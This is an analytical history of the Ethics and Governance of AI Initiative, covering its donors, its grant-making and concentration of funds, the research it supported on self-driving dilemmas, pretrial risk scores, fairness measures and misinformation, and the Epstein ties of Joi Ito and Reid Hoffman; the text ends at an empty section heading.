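# The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2022

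## Who set up the fund, and how did it give out its money?

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic programme, active from 2017 to 2022, that paid for research, journalism, advocacy and conferences on how artificial intelligence affects society. Its donors announced it in January 2017 as the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with $27 million in pledges. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society were its "anchor institutions", which in practice meant that they received most of the money and helped to find the other recipients. The Initiative gave a total of $23,325,884 to 39 grantees.

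The fullest account of how the fund worked is the 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth of the consultancy Caribou Digital. The Miami Foundation, the charity that held the fund's money, commissioned it. This is a greater concern for the evaluation's judgments about impact than for its financial figures, though one or two of those figures don't add up.

### The field in 2016

Etulain and colleagues list events from 2016, while the donors were planning. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that a program that scored how likely defendants were to reoffend was biased against Black people. A man died in the first fatal crash of a car driving on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to recommend good practice,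 with academic and civil-society members as well as companies.

The evaluators drew up this list years later, and it may be a little too tidy, since it matches the three areas the first grants covered: criminal justice, autonomous vehicles, and media and information quality. Martin Tisné of Luminate, a funder that belongs to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group of organisations, gave a vaguer account, recalling "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

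Other donors were already funding work on AI when the fund launched. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* (2017), an article in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, lists some of that funding. The Future of Life Institute, which worries about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, had $10 million from Elon Musk. A new centre at Berkeley had $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, and Cambridge had $12 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Inside Philanthropy called the new fund the largest pool so far for this kind of work, and thought its mix of donors made its public-interest mission more credible than that of the Partnership on AI, which only industry funded.

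The anchors wanted to work on harms that were already happening. A month after the launch, Urs Gasser, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'" than on systems with an important effect on people's lives now. Gasser's examples were judges and banks whose algorithms might treat minorities unfairly, and social media that promotes fake news. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later described its three domains on its website as "near-term arenas".

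The two anchors had different strengths. The Media Lab builds things. It had about 27 research groups at the time, and its Moral Machine website had already collected 2.5 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The Berkman Klein Center grew out of Harvard Law School and has a record of helping new institutions get started, including Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences. The two already ran a joint programme, Assembly, in which technology professionals took a three-week course at Harvard and then spent twelve weeks building projects.

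### The pledges

According to Omidyar Network (2017), Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network each committed $10 million at the launch. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Omidyar Network is Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic investment firm. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, whose endowment came from a newspaper fortune, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. Nearly three quarters of the pledged money came from two Silicon Valley fortunes.

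The 2022 evaluation counts only $26 million. It lists the same sums for Hoffman, Knight and Hewlett, credits the Omidyar $10 million to Luminate, and omits Pallotta. Pallotta was among the donors in the fund's July 2017 announcement but was no longer on the funder list by September 2018, when the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018) appeared. The $1 million gap equals Pallotta's pledge. The simplest explanation is that the money never arrived, but this is a guess, because none of these documents gives a reason.

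The money pledged in January had not yet been paid to the fund. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *The Miami Foundation* (2017), dates Hewlett's award to August 7, four weeks after the fund announced its first grants.

The Initiative had no legal body of its own, so Hewlett made the grant to the Miami Foundation as its fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds and pays out money on a project's behalf. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* explains that the Miami Foundation was chosen because it had long managed funds for others, including Knight, and would handle the day-to-day administration.

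### Who decided

On July 10, 2017, the fund announced a first round of $7.6 million for nine organisations. The two anchors got $5.9 million (78%). The other seven groups shared $1.7 million, and included AI Now, a research institute in New York, and FAT ML, a conference on fairness and accountability in machine learning.

The governing board that the donors had promised in January most likely approved this round, though this is hard to confirm. Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Knight were to sit on that board with the two anchors "to distribute awards". The July announcement from Omidyar Network (2017) names no decision-makers, and the steering committee that the 2022 evaluation describes did not exist until October.

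The Knight Foundation listed eight "principals" of the fund. Hoffman, Omidyar and Alberto Ibargüen, Knight's president, were donors or represented them. Four others ran the anchors or programmes inside them: Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi at MIT, and Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard. Ito directed the Media Lab until the Epstein scandal of 2019. The eighth principal, Danielle Citron, was a law professor at the University of Maryland and belonged to neither group.

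A date in the evaluation's footnotes supports this reading. The anchors had written a joint proposal in April 2017, and on June 1, less than six weeks before the announcement, they sent a cover memo to the "Fund Principals". If the principals did approve the round, people from the anchors sat on the body that gave their own institutions more than three quarters of the money. It is unclear from the announcements whether they recused themselves from that decision. Recusal may not have mattered much, because the donors had already chosen the two centres as anchors in January, before the centres wrote their proposal.

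In October 2017, the steering committee had 18 members, 6 of whom could vote. It advised on process and on the choice of grantees, and it hired Tim Hwang as director. According to CNAS's *Tim Hwang*, his previous job was leading Google's public policy work on AI. Hwang coordinated the selection of projects with the two anchor institutions and oversaw all the grants. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* describes the center's part as "a key strategic and advisory role".

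The committee and the director were supposed to decide quickly, respond to opportunities as they came up, and avoid an overly formal selection process, an approach Etulain and colleagues call a "Silicon Valley mindset". This made some sense because the field was small in 2017, most of the people working in it knew each other, and a long application round would have taken small groups a good deal of time. But a fund that finds its grantees through people it knows will tend to support groups already close to it.

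### Three channels

The fund gave out its money in three ways. The anchors received annual grants, Berkman Klein for three years and the Media Lab for two. Network grants went to outside organisations that Hwang and the anchors found through their contacts. The rest was awarded through an open competition, the AI and the News Challenge. The totals come from the evaluation, and the shares and averages are calculated from them.

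| Channel | Awards | Total | Share of the money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchors | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% | $2.9 million |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% | $279,000 |
| AI and the News Challenge | 7 | $750,000 | 3% | $107,000 |
| All | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% | $569,000 |

Of the anchors' money, Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 and the Media Lab $6,167,663.

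Network grants reached organisations that neither anchor controlled, some of them quite combative. The largest, $750,000, equalled the whole budget of the open competition. It was start-up money for The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, co-founded by Julia Angwin, lead author of the ProPublica investigation. Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the media, received $700,000 for work on media manipulation. AI Now received $662,000, and the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union received $500,000 for a campaign against government use of face recognition.

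Five more Harvard bodies received network grants, totalling about $1.3 million: the Shorenstein Center, a law school programme on armed conflict ($280,685), the engineering school ($135,000), the Safra Center for Ethics ($120,000) and an "accelerator" for Assembly projects ($60,000). Grants also went to two groups that the anchors had helped start: Digital Asia Hub, a research group in Hong Kong that Berkman Klein had incubated ($100,000), and the Data Nutrition Project, which began in Assembly and makes labels for datasets ($230,000). Altogether, about a fifth of the money for outside organisations went to other parts of Harvard or to groups the anchors had helped start.

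The evaluation also lists Hwang as the recipient of one of two grants for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on investigating disinformation. The other went to the University of Texas at Austin. The evaluation puts each grant at $400,000, but that can't be right, because the other grants in the network channel leave only about $460,000 of the channel's total for these two combined.

The initiative held the open competition even though the Knight Foundation had said at the launch that no open call was planned. Applications were open from September 12 to October 12, 2018, though the evaluation dates the challenge to 2019, when the winners were due to be told. Anyone in the world could apply, including companies and individuals, as long as they wrote in English and addressed one of four set problems about AI and the news. Hwang told the evaluators that the grants were for "prototype-style projects",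 often from people without an established organisation behind them.

The open challenge received more than 500 applications. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018), half came from outside the United States. The Initiative's staff read the applications with outside experts and representatives of Knight, then made the final choice themselves. Seven applicants won between $75,000 and $150,000 each. The Initiative named its reviewers in *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*. It was never that open about the network grants. The reviewers included people at Google, Apple and Microsoft, and one at the Seattle Times, which was among the winners. The announcement mentions no rule about reviewers judging applications from their own employers.

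### Where the money ended up

Berkman Klein and the five other Harvard bodies received about $9.6 million, or 41% of everything the Initiative gave away. Harvard and the MIT Media Lab together received 68%. Etulain and colleagues find that academic institutions received 80% of the money, research organisations and think tanks 5%, advocacy groups 5%, media outlets 4% and technology companies 2%.

This would be unremarkable for a university research programme, but the founders had promised more. The Knight Foundation described the goal as supporting "work around the world", and the Berkman Klein Center stressed the need to involve people in the Global South.

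The evaluators counted 6 of the 39 grantees as working outside the United States: two in South America, two in the United Kingdom and two in Asia. This looks slightly too low, because it seems to omit the University of Regina, in Canada, and Access Now, a digital rights group that the July 2017 announcement placed in Brussels. Including both brings the figure to 8 of 39, or about a fifth.

The money was distributed less evenly across regions than the number of grantees was. The four grantees in Latin America and Asia received $555,021 between them, or 2.4% of the total. They were ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology policy institute; Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation; Digital Asia Hub; and Tattle, which builds fact-checking tools in India. ITS Rio complained in its final report that organisations in the Global North dominated policy debates about AI.

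Grantees' locations don't fully show who benefited from the funding. Berkman Klein and ITS Rio used some of theirs to host a symposium in 2017 for more than 170 people from over 40 countries, although a three-day conference doesn't let an organisation hire staff, as a grant does.

The evaluators themselves are mildly critical, saying the Initiative "could have done more" on diversity of geography and institutions. They recommend that future funders survey the field before choosing grantees, and perhaps set a quota or cap on the number of grants to certain types of organisation or certain countries.

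The Initiative's own record gives the first suggestion some support. Two of the seven winners of the open competition, Chequeado and Tattle, came from outside the United States. Among the other 32 grantees, the evaluators counted four from outside the country, or six if Regina and Access Now are included. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the expectation that an open call finds people the organisers don't already know. The open competition received only 3% of the money.

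The anchors received 62% of the money through only 5 of the 41 awards, so almost any cap on the number of grants could have left their share unchanged. Only a limit on each institution's share of the money would have changed that, and the donors would have had to agree to it before naming the anchors.

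## What did the researchers it paid for find?

Etulain and colleagues list 256 publications and other outputs from 30 of the grantees, and say that the list is incomplete. It includes both *Nature* papers and newspaper stories about Walmart's robots and an AI-assisted cat door. The anchors' listed research includes the Moral Machine study, work on pretrial risk scores, and a comparison of AI ethics principles. Outside groups with network grants ran experiments on fake news, proposed a test for discrimination by algorithms, and surveyed AI researchers.

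### Whom should a self-driving car save?

The Moral Machine website went online in June 2016, before the Initiative existed. The Initiative later supported four Media Lab researchers among the eight authors who analysed the results. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) studied how people think a driverless car should choose between lives when it can't avoid a crash.

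The site showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 tested each of six contrasts twice: men or women, young or old, fit or large, high or low status, humans or pets, and more lives or fewer. The software also randomised which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of survival, averaged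 over the others.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than that of old ones. Visitors had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

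Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents cared much less about saving the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Its respondents had a stronger preference for saving women and the young, and a much weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Respondents in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status, and those in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

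It is unclear what a government should do with these findings. In 2017 a German ethics commission published rules for automated driving that forbid distinctions based on personal features, such as age. This conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who refuse to favour children should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. They don't say that Germany should change its rules. The Media Lab told the fund that a member of the commission had called the lab's research important to the drafting of the rules. Even if it was, the commission didn't adopt the public's preference on age, and Germany wrote the ban into its road traffic law in 2021.

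The sample is a weakness because visitors chose to take part and, as the researchers acknowledge, may not represent their countries. But I think it is a more serious problem that the site offered only two answers, which even a perfectly representative sample would not fix.

Participants could not ask the car to ignore age, sex and status. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a reply published in *Nature* in 2020, most people chose it. In the dilemmas, the car also identifies everyone in front of it and predicts with certainty who will die, which Awad and colleagues themselves call technologically unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence of how people rank lives when they have to and of how much that ranking varies between cultures, but much weaker evidence that they want cars to rank lives at all.

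### Predicting crime or preventing it

A pretrial risk assessment is a statistical score that helps a judge decide whether to jail or release an accused person before trial. Many reformers in the United States liked these scores because they could replace cash bail, which keeps people in jail when they are too poor to pay. After ProPublica's 2016 investigation, the debate was mostly about whether the scores were biased against Black defendants.

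Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, thought this was the wrong argument. They questioned the purpose of the scores, because a judge can learn from a score that someone is likely to be arrested again, but not what would make this less likely. Two of the five authors, Joi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, were also principals of the fund, and the evaluators list the paper among the Initiative's outputs.

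Most risk tools use regression, which weights each factor by how well it predicts the outcome. A factor can predict crime without causing it. In one of the paper's examples, heavy policing leads to more arrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, and a court might send the defendant to a programme to change his attitude. This would achieve little, because the policing that produced the arrests would continue. According to the paper, machine learning makes the problem worse, since it finds more of these correlations and makes them harder to interpret.

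They would rather have courts test what works, ideally by assigning people at random to different treatments. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. They would still use machine learning to suggest which causes are worth testing.

The argument is strongest where the court's own decision affects the risk. Barabas and colleagues cite evidence that high bail, which often means jail before trial, increases reoffending in the long run. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen make the related point in *Making a Murderer* that explaining a risk tool properly requires understanding how it affects the institutions that use it. But a judge has to decide about the person in court today, and good experimental trials take years. Even a proven treatment works better for some people than for others, so deciding who should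 get it still requires some prediction.

The anchors took their doubts to lawmakers before the paper came out. In November 2017, eleven Harvard and MIT researchers, including Ito, Zittrain and Urs Gasser, wrote *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). The legislature was considering risk assessment tools as part of a criminal justice reform, and they urged it to look more thoroughly at the pros and cons. According to Etulain and colleagues, legislators then changed the bill in line with the recommendations. The evidence for this is the anchors' own reports and an interview with Ito. Legislators had also adopted some transparency amendments before the letter went out, including one to publish aggregate data on pretrial services, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

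The tone was harsher by 2019, when twenty-seven researchers, including Zittrain and Martha Minow of the Berkman Klein Center, signed an open statement against using risk assessments to reduce jail populations. The center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019) summarises their case that many tools define flight and danger too broadly to measure the risks the law requires judges to consider, and that no tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

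On the second charge, *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*, an article that links to the statement, reports that 92% of the people flagged for violence by the widely used Public Safety Assessment will not be arrested for a violent crime before trial. Violence in this period is so rare that a model built only to be right as often as possible would flag nobody.

The flag can still be informative. If, hypothetically, 2% of unflagged people were later arrested for a violent crime, the 8% rate among flagged people would be four times as high. But the 8% figure shows that a label like "high risk" can hide a small probability. Whether an 8% chance of arrest justifies jailing someone is a legal and moral question that more accurate statistics wouldn't settle.

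Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied to critics of the tools the same month, in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. They pointed out that American jails held at least half a million people awaiting trial, many only because they couldn't afford bail, and that few of the judges who disliked the scores had suggested an alternative. This is a fair challenge, because a flawed score may still be better than cash bail. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* took a middle position, accepting that scores might help to release people automatically but not that anyone should be detained on the basis of a score alone.

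Academics also sent *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* to an Illinois Supreme Court commission on pretrial practices. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023. Its law lets courts use risk scores, but not as the only reason to keep someone in jail.

### A test for discrimination

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute examined fairness under European law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, which the evaluators list among the Initiative's outputs. European judges decide discrimination cases one at a time, based on the context. They choose which groups to compare and rarely say how large a gap between them has to be before it is illegal, so a programmer has no fixed rule to put into software.

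The three argue that software can produce consistent evidence for people to judge. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It first tests whether a group makes up a larger share of the people who were turned down than of the people who were accepted. It then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a company with two departments.

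| Department | Women accepted | Women rejected | Men accepted | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Marketing | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Both | 30 | 70 | 45 | 55 |

Women make up 70 of the 125 rejected applicants (56%) but only 30 of the 75 accepted (40%), a disparity of 16 percentage points. But within engineering, women are 20% of both groups, and within marketing they are 80% of both, so the conditional disparity is zero. Women did worse overall because most of them applied to marketing, which rejected three quarters of its applicants.

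If marketing had instead accepted 15 women and 10 men, women would be 65 of its 75 rejections (87%) and 15 of its 25 acceptances (60%), a gap of about 27 points. Engineering's gap would still be zero. Each department has half of the applicants, so the average gap, weighted by department size, would be about 13 points.

Choosing what to condition on is difficult. If the company had steered women towards marketing, comparing applicants within each department would hide the discrimination. The measure also doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were qualified. Wachter and her colleagues would probably not see this as a defect, since their main argument is that such choices should be left to courts rather than automated.

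Amazon nevertheless added the measure to SageMaker Clarify, the software it offers cloud customers for checking AI systems for bias. This is one of the better-supported claims of influence in the evaluation, because Amazon credited the Oxford paper in a 2021 article of its own. Etulain and colleagues say the bank HSBC also adopted insights from the paper, but give no details. Neither case shows that any decision became fairer, because a company can run the test and ignore the result.

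The legal problem remains. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't specify a fairness measure or the largest acceptable gap.

### Thinking before sharing

Gordon Pennycook's group at the University of Regina studied why people share false news. People might believe it, or they might not care whether it is true. Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues suspected a third reason, that people care about accuracy but aren't thinking about it while they scroll. They tested this in *Shifting Attention to Accuracy Can Reduce Misinformation Online*, which *Nature* published in 2021. The evaluators count the paper as an Initiative output.

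In their survey experiments, a headline's truth strongly affected whether people judged it accurate, but had little effect on whether they would share it. Asking people to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline first made them better at choosing which headlines to share. The researchers then tried this on Twitter, with 5,379 users who had previously shared links from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate poorly. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by about 5%.

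That is a small change, but a prompt costs almost nothing and a platform could show it to millions of people. The replications are mixed but mostly favourable. In 2021, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated an earlier Pennycook experiment on COVID-19 headlines and found no effect among the first 701 participants, then a small one after expanding the sample to 1,583. In 2022, Pennycook and his co-author David Rand pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%.

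Prompts probably have a real effect, but it is much smaller than the problem. They can help people who would recognise a false story with a moment's thought, but do little for those who have thought about the story and believe it.

Most of these experiments also measured what people said they would share. The companies that could measure real behaviour at scale have published little about it. Pennycook told the evaluators that his team was working with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to test the prompt on Google products. The team had also advised TikTok on an experiment, but TikTok never told them the results.

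### What researchers and institutions said they wanted

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, surveyed AI researchers about their views on AI. The fund shared the cost with the Open Philanthropy Project and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

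Of these, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. In a similar survey in 2016 the figure was 47%, but the 2019 survey defined safety more broadly, so some of the increase may come from the wording. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked a larger group in 2023, about 70% wanted safety to have a higher priority. In the GovAI survey, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Only 22% thought researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought this of a general description of the methods.

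The surveyed researchers' views on military work depended on its type. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Almost a third (31%) said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to build such weapons, though this is easier to say in a survey than to do.

The researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the American public did (0.73 versus 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 3) and the United Nations more (1.74 versus 1.06). Both groups trusted Facebook less than any other American technology company.

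Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat weaker publication records. The sample also leaves out many engineers who build products and rarely publish. The answers are best read as the views of one group of researchers in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center analyzed 36 prominent sets of AI principles from governments, companies, advocacy groups and others for *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020. They found eight recurring themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, and human control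 in only 69%.

Fjeld and colleagues saw signs of a consensus, especially in the more recent documents. But they chose the documents for their prominence, and organisations that publish such documents read and borrow from one another's work. A company and a civil rights group can also both endorse fairness and disagree completely about a risk score, as the argument over pretrial tools shows. Governments have since turned some of these themes into binding rules, above all in the EU's AI Act, and the comparison is now most useful as a record of what organisations were willing to promise before the law required it.

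### How often other researchers cited the work

Pennycook told the evaluators that the dozen or more papers from his grant had received well over 2,000 citations. Most of the Initiative's research was cited less. Etulain and colleagues randomly sampled 45 academic works, which had between 0 and 985 citations each. Fifteen (33%) had 100 or more, and 14 (31%) had five or fewer. They counted citations no later than spring 2022, when the newest papers were about a year old, so some counts may be low because the papers were new.

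## Did Epstein's money or industry influence compromise the fund?

The Initiative faced two accusations in the second half of 2019. The first concerned Joi Ito, director of the Media Lab and one of the fund's principals, who had spent years seeking donations to the lab from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The second came from a former researcher in Ito's group, who argued that "ethical AI" was a way for technology companies to avoid regulation and that the Initiative had helped them.

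There is no sign that Epstein's money went to the Initiative, but two of its principals, Ito and Reid Hoffman, met him after it began. The accusation of industry influence is fairly well supported for the Media Lab's leadership, but much less so for the research.

### Ito's resignation

Federal authorities arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in jail on August 10. Five days later Ito published *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein* on the Media Lab's website. He wrote that he had met Epstein in 2013, invited him to the lab and visited several of his homes, but had never seen evidence of the abuse. He also admitted that Epstein had invested in his private venture funds. On August 22 MIT's president, Rafael Reif, told staff and students that MIT had received about $800,000 from Epstein's foundations over 20 years.

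Hundreds of people at MIT had signed a petition supporting Ito before Ronan Farrow reported in The New Yorker on September 6 that the lab had concealed the extent of its dealings with Epstein. Ito resigned from MIT the next day. He also left the boards of the New York Times Company and the MacArthur Foundation, according to Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019). The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) reports that he also resigned from a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and from the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the Initiative's donors.

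### The gifts to MIT

MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 59 people and collected more than 610,000 emails and other documents. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) records ten gifts from Epstein, nine of them made after his conviction in 2008.

| Date | Gifts | Total | What the money was for |
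|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | $100,000 | Research by Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer |
| 2012 | 2 | $100,000 | Research by Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics |
| May 2013 | 1 | $100,000 | The Media Lab, at Ito's discretion |
| 2013–2014 | 3 | $300,000 | Research by Joscha Bach at the Media Lab |
| 2015 and 2017 | 2 | $125,000 | Research by Neri Oxman at the Media Lab |
| June 2017 | 1 | $125,000 | Lloyd again |
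| All | 10 | $850,000 | |

Epstein gave the Media Lab $525,000 after his conviction. Axios had reported more than $8 million, which probably includes gifts from other people that Epstein claimed to have arranged. He took credit for $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Gates denied that Epstein had anything to do with his gift, and the lawyers found no evidence that either man was passing on Epstein's money.

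MIT nearly returned the May 2013 gift. Its staff had found Epstein's conviction on Wikipedia, and Jeffrey Newton, the vice president in charge of fundraising, told Ito that MIT would not take the money. Newton recalled that Ito then suggested ways around the refusal, including having Epstein swap donations with someone else's foundation. Newton, general counsel Gregory Morgan and treasurer Israel Ruiz discussed the problem and decided to keep the gift and to accept further gifts if they were anonymous, fairly small and unrestricted.

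They don't seem to have enforced these conditions very strictly. Five of the Media Lab's six gifts supported a particular researcher, and Epstein advertised his support for MIT on his websites. The limit on "small" gifts was also generous. In 2017 Morgan quoted Ruiz as putting it below $5 million a year.

Ito still relies on this approval. In March 2026, after the US Justice Department released more documents, Ito (2026) wrote that MIT's senior leaders had agreed to the donations and that the investigation had confirmed he broke no laws or policies. He is right that the leaders agreed and that, contrary to some news reports, MIT had never barred Epstein as a "disqualified" donor.

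But Ito overstates how far the report cleared him. Braceras and colleagues found that the senior administrators broke no law or policy, but made no such finding about Ito. According to the report, he arranged most of Epstein's nine or more visits to campus, and no evidence shows that the central administration knew of any of them. He had also cited Harvard's acceptance of Epstein's money as a reason for MIT to take it. In November 2013 he heard that Harvard would not let a professor accept funding from Epstein, but the report found no evidence that he told anyone at MIT.

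### Did any of it reach the Initiative?

None of the ten gifts was for the Initiative, whose money was held by the Miami Foundation. Only two date from 2017, and those supported Oxman and Lloyd. The $100,000 that Ito could spend as he liked is harder to trace, and some of it may have been left when the Initiative started. Even the full amount would have added little to the $6.2 million that the Media Lab received from the Initiative.

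The remaining possibility is a donation swap, which would have hidden where the money came from. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) argued that Ito's idea seemed to have worked, since Epstein had taken credit for millions from Gates and Black and the investigation found nothing wrong with those gifts. It is pure speculation that the Initiative received money this way. The Goodwin Procter report never mentions the Initiative, but that is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because the lawyers were investigating gifts to MIT and had limited access to private emails and text messages.

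The more serious problem is that Ito helped run the Initiative as one of its principals. It is less clear whether he had a formal vote. In describing the selection process, Etulain and colleagues say how many people sat on the steering committee and how many of them could vote, but don't name them.

Ito's seat on Knight's board was a separate conflict of interest. He appears to have joined in the early 2010s, which would make him a trustee of a donor while he ran the lab that received about a quarter of the money. Foundations usually keep a trustee out of such decisions, but it is unclear whether Knight did.

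The Media Lab and Berkman Klein both received annual grants for 2017 and 2018, but only Berkman Klein received one for 2019. The evaluators list the years without explaining the difference, and the dates alone don't show whether Epstein was the reason the lab's funding stopped. The lab's second grant year ended months before his arrest, but it was still under way when the Miami Herald revived interest in his crimes in November 2018.

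The Initiative's funding also did not end the Media Lab's need for Epstein's money. In 2018, during the Initiative's second funded year, Ito tried unsuccessfully to get $1.5 million from Epstein for research by Caleb Harper, including work on whether plants communicate. In February 2019, Media Lab staff started returning a $25,000 gift from Epstein without asking Ito first. One of them pointed out to Ito that the lab had just given an award to founders of the #MeToo movement.

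### Hoffman's part

Reid Hoffman, one of the Initiative's two largest donors, also sat on the Media Lab's advisory council. He has said he knew Epstein only through raising money for the lab. According to the Goodwin Procter report, he met with Epstein and Ito at MIT in July 2013. Fortune's *Newly released emails and a Trump-ordered investigation* (Lazarus, 2025) describes Hoffman's visit to Epstein's private island in 2014, which Ito said was for fundraising and at Ito's request. In 2015 Hoffman hosted a dinner for Epstein and several technology executives, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

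Hoffman apologised in September 2019 for helping to repair Epstein's reputation. He said he had invited Epstein to the dinner because Ito told him that Epstein had passed MIT's vetting. This is plausible, since MIT was taking Epstein's money. But the administrators had insisted on anonymity so that Epstein couldn't use MIT to improve his reputation, and a dinner with some of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley gave him much of that benefit anyway.

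Hoffman also helped defend the lab. When the writer Anand Giridharadas asked about its ties to Epstein in 2019, Hoffman joined the email exchange and, according to Giridharadas, attacked him. In comments to The Daily Beast, Giridharadas asked why an independent funder was answering questions about conduct for which Ito had apologised.

In 2019 Hoffman said that he had last met Epstein in 2015, but he corrected this in February 2026 after checking his calendar. Business Today (2026) reports that he listed at least five meetings between April and July 2016 and a last one on March 24, 2018, all coordinated by Ito to raise money for the Media Lab. By March 2018 Hoffman was a donor to the Initiative, and the Media Lab was receiving money from it. This is the closest known connection between Epstein and the Initiative, but it doesn't show that Hoffman and Epstein discussed the Initiative or that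 Epstein had any say in it.

One email released in November 2025 is weaker evidence of Epstein's influence on the fund than it looks. On March 16, 2017, two months after the Initiative's launch, Epstein wrote to Hoffman that a "HUGE donor advised fund" could make up for President Trump's proposed spending cuts. He gave the arts and climate science as examples and didn't mention AI. The released emails don't show whether Hoffman replied.

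Lazarus also reports that Trump ordered the Justice Department that month to investigate Hoffman and others. Hoffman called the investigation political persecution, denied ever being Epstein's client and asked the government to publish all its files on Epstein.

On January 30, 2026, the Justice Department released about three million more pages. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reviewed the material on the university in *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026). It reported that a 2014 trust document named MIT as a last-resort beneficiary of Epstein's estate, with the money to go to student aid. Neither The Tech nor Fortune reports a link to the Initiative, though one would be easy to miss in so many pages.

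### The researchers who left

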